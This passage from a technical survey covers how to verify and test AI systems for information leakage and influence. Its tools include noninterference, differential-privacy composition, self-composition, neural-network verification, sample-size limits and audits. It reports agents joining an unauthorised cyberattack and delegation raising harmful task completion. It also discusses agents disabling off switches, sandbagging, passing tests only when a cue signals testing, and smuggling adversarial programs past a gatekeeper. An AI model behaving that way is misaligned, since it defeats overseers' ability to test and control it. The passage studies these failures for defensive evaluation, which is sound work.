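Delegation made four models more dangerous and two safer. The delegating copy's instructions also put it under pressure, for example with a deadline, which may explain some of the increase. Together, these experiments support the general warning that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but they don't show that the failures have the causes the theorems describe.

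### Loops and pipelines

The theorem about loops applies to guarantees that require another run to be possible, such as generalized noninterference, and shouldn't be extended to every kind of safety. Delegation in Ying and colleagues' experiment was a one-way pipeline without loops, yet it increased harm for four models. The programmers on the sepsis task couldn't message one another, and adding a group chat, which creates loops, partly improved safety for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and connections of 90 teams and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these.

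Information leakage is closer to what the theorem covers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, gave one agent in a group a private document and had another try to obtain its details over up to ten rounds. With six agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details when every agent could message every other, 17.0% when the agents formed a ring, and 13.0% when they formed a chain. A ring also brings agents closer together, so it is fairer to compare pairs at equal distances. Averaging the published figures over positions gives:

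| Links between attacker and target | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 6.1% |

The ring leaked more than the chain at each distance, though some of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because every link carried messages both ways, so even the chain contained feedback. A direct test would give the same agents the same task, once with one-way links and once with two-way links.

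A conversation with a person is also a loop. Suppose an adviser that wants to sell a fast-acting sleeping tablet ends its first reply by offering to compare speeds, while one that wants to sell a gentler tablet offers to compare side effects. Both answer every later question honestly and in the same way, but the person asks them different questions and so learns different facts.

An evaluator who replays the same recorded questions to both advisers misses this effect, because recorded questions can't change in response to an offer. The comparison should instead hold fixed how the person responds to each possible message. Finding the leak in Wittbold and Johnson's system required the same change, from comparing inputs to comparing strategies.

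### Fifty small influences

Differential privacy handles loops better, because its composition theorems already allow an analyst to choose each question after reading earlier answers. In a conversation, the person can play the analyst's part. Let *m_i* be the agent's message in turn *i*, *r_i* the person's reply and *g* the agent's goal. The probability of a whole conversation is

Π over *i* of P(*m_i* | history, *g*) × P(*r_i* | history, *m_i*),

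where the history contains all earlier messages and replies. Suppose that changing the goal changes the probability of any message, after any history, by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The person's factors stay the same, because the person reacts only to what the agent writes. After *k* turns, the probability of any conversation, and of any decision based on it, has therefore changed by at most a factor of *e*^(*k*ε).

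With ε = 0.1 and 50 turns, basic composition gives a total of 5. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁵ gives

0.1 × √(2 × 50 × ln 10⁵) + 50 × 0.1 × (*e*^0.1 − 1) ≈ 3.4 + 0.5 = 3.9.

The last column shows how far each total would let an agent raise a 0.5% chance that someone buys a product:

| | Total ε | Factor | Highest chance of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.55% |
| 50 turns, basic composition | 5 | 148 | 74% |
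| 50 turns, advanced composition | 3.9 | 50 | 25% |

Advanced composition gives a smaller total even if the agent uses the full limit in every turn. Suppose it chooses between two messages, sending the more persuasive one 52.5% of the time under one goal and 47.5% under the other. Over 50 turns, it sends that message about 26 times under the first goal and 24 under the second. The factor reaches 148 only if the agent sends the more persuasive message in all 50 turns, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion.

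The assumption about single messages is hard to meet. If changing the goal makes each word of a 200-word message 1% more likely, the whole message becomes about seven times as likely, so its ε is about 2. Under basic composition, keeping the total for 50 turns at 0.1 would require an ε of 0.002 per message.

Actual influence may grow more slowly than these limits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, leakage rose for two or three rounds and then levelled off, since later rounds mostly repeated what the agents had already shared. The experiment doesn't test the theorems, because the agents had no known limit per round.

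### Changing an agent after testing it

Making a language model deterministic could break a guarantee. Suppose the company agent always declines to discuss a sale when there is one, and declines 49% of the time when there isn't, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a sale. If the operator sets the model to always give its most probable answer, the agent never declines when there is no sale, so a refusal proves that there is one.

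Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can make new behaviours likely as well as old ones unlikely, so it is not refinement in the strict sense. It may therefore break even observational determinism, which refinement preserves. Measuring leakage before and after each kind of change would test both predictions.

Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, proves that an engineer can split a component into parts without breaking the original policy, as long as no part gains a connection that the policy denied to the whole. The result holds for plain noninterference, Rushby's definition, TA-security and TO-security. By analogy, a company could replace the agent that checks documents with a team of agents, provided that no agent on the team can send text that bypasses the check. The proof assumes deterministic machines, so for language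 models the surrounding software would have to enforce the limits on connections.

Larger teams often add recipients that the original policy didn't allow. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents and no attacker. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents added in the larger arrangements reached 52.2%. This rate was zero by definition in the two-agent arrangement, which had no added agents. Leakage also varied 150-fold depending on the software framework.

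### Copies of one model

The additive limits require independent random choices, so they don't cover copies of a language model that share a random seed. Copies with separate seeds can still make the same mistakes. If each of three reviewers misses a certain fault in 10% of programs and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in only 0.1% of programs. Three copies that miss it in the same programs will all miss it in 10%. The additive theorems limit what outputs reveal about an input, so they don't limit how often reviewers err together.

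Divided responsibility seems to explain the gap on the sepsis task better than shared blind spots do. Having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, which might suggest shared blind spots. But Srinivasan and colleagues also made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This worked well with three of the five models, and adding a written safety specification made it more reliable. The responsible programmer was another copy of the same model, so the copies could evidently find the problem when it was their job.

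Copies of a model can also behave differently in different roles. GPT-5 carried out 22.5% of the hazardous tasks in full when working alone, but 61.2% when a more permissive model delegated them to it. A model's safety score may therefore not apply to every copy of it in a team.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

The theorems behind all these predictions concern worst-case adversaries, such as McLean's Trojan horse, which leaks data on purpose. One objection is that most AI agents are just trying to finish a task, so we should ask how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Franco and Gershenson consider a definition of this kind, which counts an agent as safe if the inputs it normally receives rarely lead to a dangerous action. They point out that it does not protect against a malicious person, who can pick a rare input that causes one.

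The objection is right that the limits can greatly overstate typical effects, as with the factor of 148. But connecting agents also changes which inputs they usually receive. Suppose β₁ becomes dangerous only when it receives one particular number out of a million. In tests with random numbers, it looks almost perfectly safe. If its partner sends that number as part of its normal work, the pair fails every time, though neither agent is malicious.

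The sepsis teams had no attacker either, and neither did Ogundoyin and Ikram's agents. Franco and Gershenson also discuss a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 90% of the agents active there took part in a cyberattack, even though they recognised it was outside their task. Franco and Gershenson think the behaviour spread between agents through the messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the complete system over many rounds, because failures like this can take time to emerge.

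## Verifying and testing comparisons on real systems

Proving that a program satisfies noninterference requires covering every pair of runs with the same low input, but most verification tools examine one run at a time. *Self-composition* lets these tools check pairs by joining two copies of the program into one, so that a single run of the combined program contains two runs of the original.

### Two copies of a four-line program

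Take a program with a secret input *h*, a public input *l* and a public output *o*. The copy has the same instructions but new variable names, marked with a prime, so the two can't affect each other. The table gives the value each line assigns:

| Line | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| x := h + l | *x* = *h* + *l* | *x′* = *h′* + *l′* |
| y := h | *y* = *h* | *y′* = *h′* |
| x := x − y | *x* = *l* | *x′* = *l′* |
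| o := x | *o* = *l* | *o′* = *l′* |

Noninterference is now an ordinary claim about one program: if *l* = *l′* at the start, then *o* = *o′* at the end. The last line shows that it holds for all values of *h* and *h′*. A tool that only tracks secrecy labels would reject this program, because *x* and *y* both receive secret data.

If the second line were "y := 2h", the output would be *l* − *h*. A checker could then return a counterexample, such as *l* = *l′* = 0, *h* = 0 and *h′* = 1, where the outputs are 0 and −1.

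*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) writes the claim as a condition before and after the combined program runs:

{*l* = *l′*} *P*; *P′* {*o* = *o′*}.

Here the copy *P′* starts after *P* finishes. If either loops forever, the combined program never reaches the final condition, so this version of the check does not detect leaks through whether a program stops.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* quotes Terauchi and Aiken's finding that automatic tools could not verify many realistic programs this way. To see why, suppose a program uses a loop to scramble *l* a thousand times and then outputs the result. If the copies run one after the other, the checker has to work out what a thousand scrambles do before it can compare the outputs. But if the copies alternate, doing one scramble each, the checker only has to show that equal values stay equal after each round.

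*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) also uses self-composition to compare leaks, combining two runs each of two programs to check whether one ever leaks more than the other. If both programs are deterministic and program B's output distinguishes every pair of secrets that program A's does, then A leaks no more than B for any prior, under either Shannon entropy or min-entropy. A designer could thus prove that a new login screen leaks no more than a simple password checker, without calculating either leak.

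### Why a third run costs more

Each change between "for all" and "there exists" in a HyperLTL formula makes it much harder to check, because the checker has to store more. Observational determinism only uses "for all", so the checker can follow a suspected violation step by step and store just the current pair of states, which takes about 40 bits for a system with a million states.

Generalized noninterference also requires a third run to exist. While following the first two runs, the checker must track every state the third might be in, because which choices will work can depend on later steps. Recording this set takes one bit per state, so a system with a million states needs a million bits and has 2^1,000,000 possible sets. Another change of quantifier can require tracking sets of these sets.

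Checking takes much less memory for systems that never return to an earlier state. Finkbeiner reports that polynomial memory is enough for any number of quantifier alternations, and logarithmic memory is enough if the possible runs form a tree. An auditor can therefore check even a complicated formula against a set of recorded logs, though the result applies only to those logs.

Most checkers also need help with properties that require a matching run to exist. According to Macedo and Pacheco, many require the user to supply a rule for finding that run. Their own tool doesn't, but their example check of a conference system covers at most three reviewers and three articles.

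### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network that classifies data or controls a device is usually deterministic, so self-composition applies to it directly. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) observe in *SMiLE* that verifiers for properties of several runs all put several copies of the network into one query.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking noninterference is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A violation is quick to confirm given the two inputs that show it, but no known algorithm can always rule one out in polynomial time. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and sometimes outputs 1 if it has one. If all the inputs are secret, noninterference means that the output is constant,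 so checking it settles whether the formula has a solution.

Wurm also argues that exact noninterference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually violate it, often by a margin too small to matter. Researchers have therefore concentrated on two looser requirements.

*Global robustness* requires similar inputs to have similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement only where the network is confident of its classification. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the output may move. Both tools pass the two inputs through the network together and calculate bounds on the difference at each layer, much as a program verifier can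 alternate between two copies of a loop. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, the tools split the problem into smaller cases.

As these verifiers define it, *counterfactual fairness* requires that changing a protected attribute, such as race or sex, not change the classification. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) checks this on a "dual network" made from two copies of the original network. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checks a version limited to confident classifications, using networks built from logic gates instead of ordinary neurons.

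| Work | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues | 300 neurons, for avoiding aircraft collisions | Robustness proved in 182 to 6,742 seconds, depending on the confidence threshold |
| Athavale and colleagues | 500 neurons, for recognising activities from 561 sensor readings | Robustness proved in under 3 seconds for very small input changes |
| Fukuda and colleagues | Five networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons | 319 of 817 robustness problems solved |
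| Kresse and colleagues | Three layers of 50 to 300 gates | Confidence threshold for fairness found within 8 hours, except for credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer |
| Huang and colleagues | Five credit and loan-type classifiers, altered to be fair | Fairness proved for two within 1,800 seconds |

The previous tool for confident robustness had handled networks of at most 15 neurons. A smaller network can, however, be harder to verify than a larger one. Athavale and colleagues could not prove the same property within two hours for an 80-neuron physics network at confidence thresholds of 80% or lower. The 500-neuron network was easier, perhaps because its training had favoured small weights.

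The proofs for larger networks cover much less. For image networks, Fukuda and colleagues considered only images whose pixels each differed from a chosen picture by at most 12/256 of the brightness range. Even so, they solved only 50 of 156 problems for the 9,518-neuron network.

In the fairness experiment, Huang and colleagues set every connection from the protected attribute to zero, so the attribute had no effect, but the search still ran out of time on three of the five networks. Finding violations was easier. In another test, the tool found a violation in each of three networks retrained to reduce bias, even though they discriminated on only 1.0% to 2.6% of sampled inputs, down from 9.3% before retraining.

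Such results are a reason to build the property into the network. Francobaldi and colleagues add two simpler networks to a complex one to set lower and upper limits on its internal values. They clip any value outside these limits, and adjust the simpler networks until no pair of inputs can violate the requirement. The guarantee holds whatever the complex network computes, although the limits may restrict that network more than necessary.

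Language models have billions of parameters and usually generate text by random sampling, so they are far beyond what these proofs can handle. Evaluators have to run the models and compare the results.

### How many runs a comparison takes

For a randomised system, the comparison is between two probability distributions over outputs. Their *total variation distance*, Δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves that telling identical distributions from ones at least Δ apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² runs in each condition, even if there are only two possible outputs. This is because chance moves an observed frequency by roughly 1/√*n* in *n* runs, and *n* must be large enough to make that smaller than Δ.

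To detect a change in the probability of one outcome from *p* to *q*, the standard formula for the number of runs per condition is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The last column of the table gives the smallest influence bound, in the sense of differential privacy, that would permit the change:

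| Change in probability | Runs per condition | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 0.22 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 0.11 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 0.69 |

An evaluator would therefore need about 3,100 customers to detect the sales trick that raises purchases from 50% to 55%. Effects on rare outcomes are harder to detect. If a change of goal doubles the chance that an agent disables its off switch, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the increase takes nearly half a million runs.

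Testing whether the whole output distribution has changed takes even more runs when there are many possible outputs. The number of runs needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible outputs, which makes the test infeasible for free text. Evaluators instead test one chosen feature, such as whether the agent disabled the switch, and a pass applies only to that feature.

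Fixing the random seed makes an AI system repeatable, so a tester can compare two runs to see whether an input changed the output. But this tests a stricter requirement than probabilistic noninterference. For example, a program that outputs a secret bit XORed with a random bit satisfies probabilistic noninterference, even though changing the secret changes its output for every seed.

### What an audit of ε can prove

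Privacy auditing shows what sampling can and can't establish about a bound on influence. An auditor picks two adjacent databases and an event, such as "the answer is above 100". The auditor then runs the program many times on each database and counts how often the event occurs.

Suppose it occurs in 6,000 of 10,000 runs on one database and 3,000 of 10,000 on the other. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true probabilities are at least 0.590 and at most 0.309. Since ε-differential privacy limits their ratio to *e*^ε, it follows that

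ε ≥ ln(0.590/0.309) ≈ 0.65.

The audit would disprove a vendor's promise of ε = 0.5. It wouldn't confirm a promise of ε = 1, because a different event or pair of databases might give a larger ratio. A program that prints a patient's diagnosis once in a million runs has no finite ε, but the diagnosis has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs.

The lower bound can also be far below the true ε. For a program that always prints the secret, ε is infinite. After 1,000 runs on each database, the event "prints 1" has occurred every time on one and never on the other, but the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 5.6. An upper bound requires a proof about the program, such as the calculation for Laplace noise.

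An evaluator with access to a language model's next-word probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a whole reply under each of two goals, instead of estimating it by counting samples. If one reply is ten times as likely under one goal as under the other, ε for that message is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. But an upper bound on ε would still have to cover every possible reply to every possible conversation.

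### People cannot be rerun

The proposed definition of non-manipulation limits a conversation's effect on each person. A randomised trial can estimate only the average effect, because nobody can reset a person and run the conversation again. A small average effect therefore does not show that a system meets the definition.

Each of the following effects on individuals would produce a trial in which purchases rise from 50% to 55%:

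| What the sales trick does | Largest individual ε |
|---|---|
| Raises every customer's chance of buying from 50% to 55% | 0.11 |
| Turns 5% of customers from certain refusal to certain purchase, and doesn't affect the rest | Infinite |
| Turns 30% from certain refusal to certain purchase, and 25% the other way | Infinite |

A trial can still refute a claimed bound. If every person satisfied

P(*d* | conversation) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*d* | baseline),

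then averaging both sides over all participants would give the same inequality for the group. A group that violates the bound must therefore contain at least one person for whom it fails. The values of 0.2 to 0.6 from Google DeepMind's manipulation trial are, in this sense, estimated lower bounds on the largest individual effect. As in a privacy audit, no trial result can supply an upper bound.

Splitting participants by age or experience may reveal larger effects, but each subgroup then needs as many people as the original trial. Simulated participants can be rerun, but they may not respond as people do.

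Limiting how much the agent's goal affects its messages also limits how much the goal affects anyone's decision, as in the fifty-turn conversation. This could give a guarantee for every individual without rerunning anyone's decision, but it would require an upper bound on ε for the agent's messages, which no audit can provide.

### When passing a test is not enough

Suppose one agent always follows its instructions, and another follows them only when some cue suggests that it is being tested. If every test contains the cue, both agents produce the same results with the same probabilities, so repeating the tests won't distinguish them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this argument. When agents can respond to signs of being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class of agents that behave alike in those tests,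 and can't single out an aligned one. Xu classes both this evaluation awareness and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as two-run properties.

Any finite test misses some inputs. If an agent fails only on a few unusual ones, it will rarely fail in use. The gap is more worrying if the agent relies on a cue that distinguishes testing from deployment, because it could then pass every test and still fail every day after deployment.

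However, the result assumes that tests differ detectably from real use and that agents of the second kind are possible, and it gives no estimate of how likely such agents are. Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by drawing them at random from real tasks. A long series of passes is then good evidence that the agent rarely fails on tasks of that kind, though future tasks may be different.

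Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can expose failures and measure compliance under the conditions tested. To distinguish agents that behave alike in every test, evaluators would need evidence other than inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model.

### What a rulebook can still guarantee

Reading the code doesn't always settle the matter either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for refusing them, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

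A program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a safe if it finds one. This program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Replacing the search with any other computation gives a program that is harmless exactly if that computation never stops. A rulebook that certified all harmless programs and only those would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

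Which verdicts the gatekeeper can eventually confirm depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret bit is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy fails in both columns because some leaks show only as an item missing from one of the two runs, and that item might still appear later. But if the two runs publish different items in the same position, the violation is certain.

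Putting a time limit on programs makes every requirement checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them to the limit. This worst case arises with adversarial programs and was not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. But an AI system trying to get a harmful program past the checker would have a reason to write an adversarial one.

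The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can reject all other programs without determining whether they are secure. Tracking secrecy labels can provide such a list. This method would reject the four-line program at the start of this section, even though that program is secure, but the assistant could resubmit it as "o := l".
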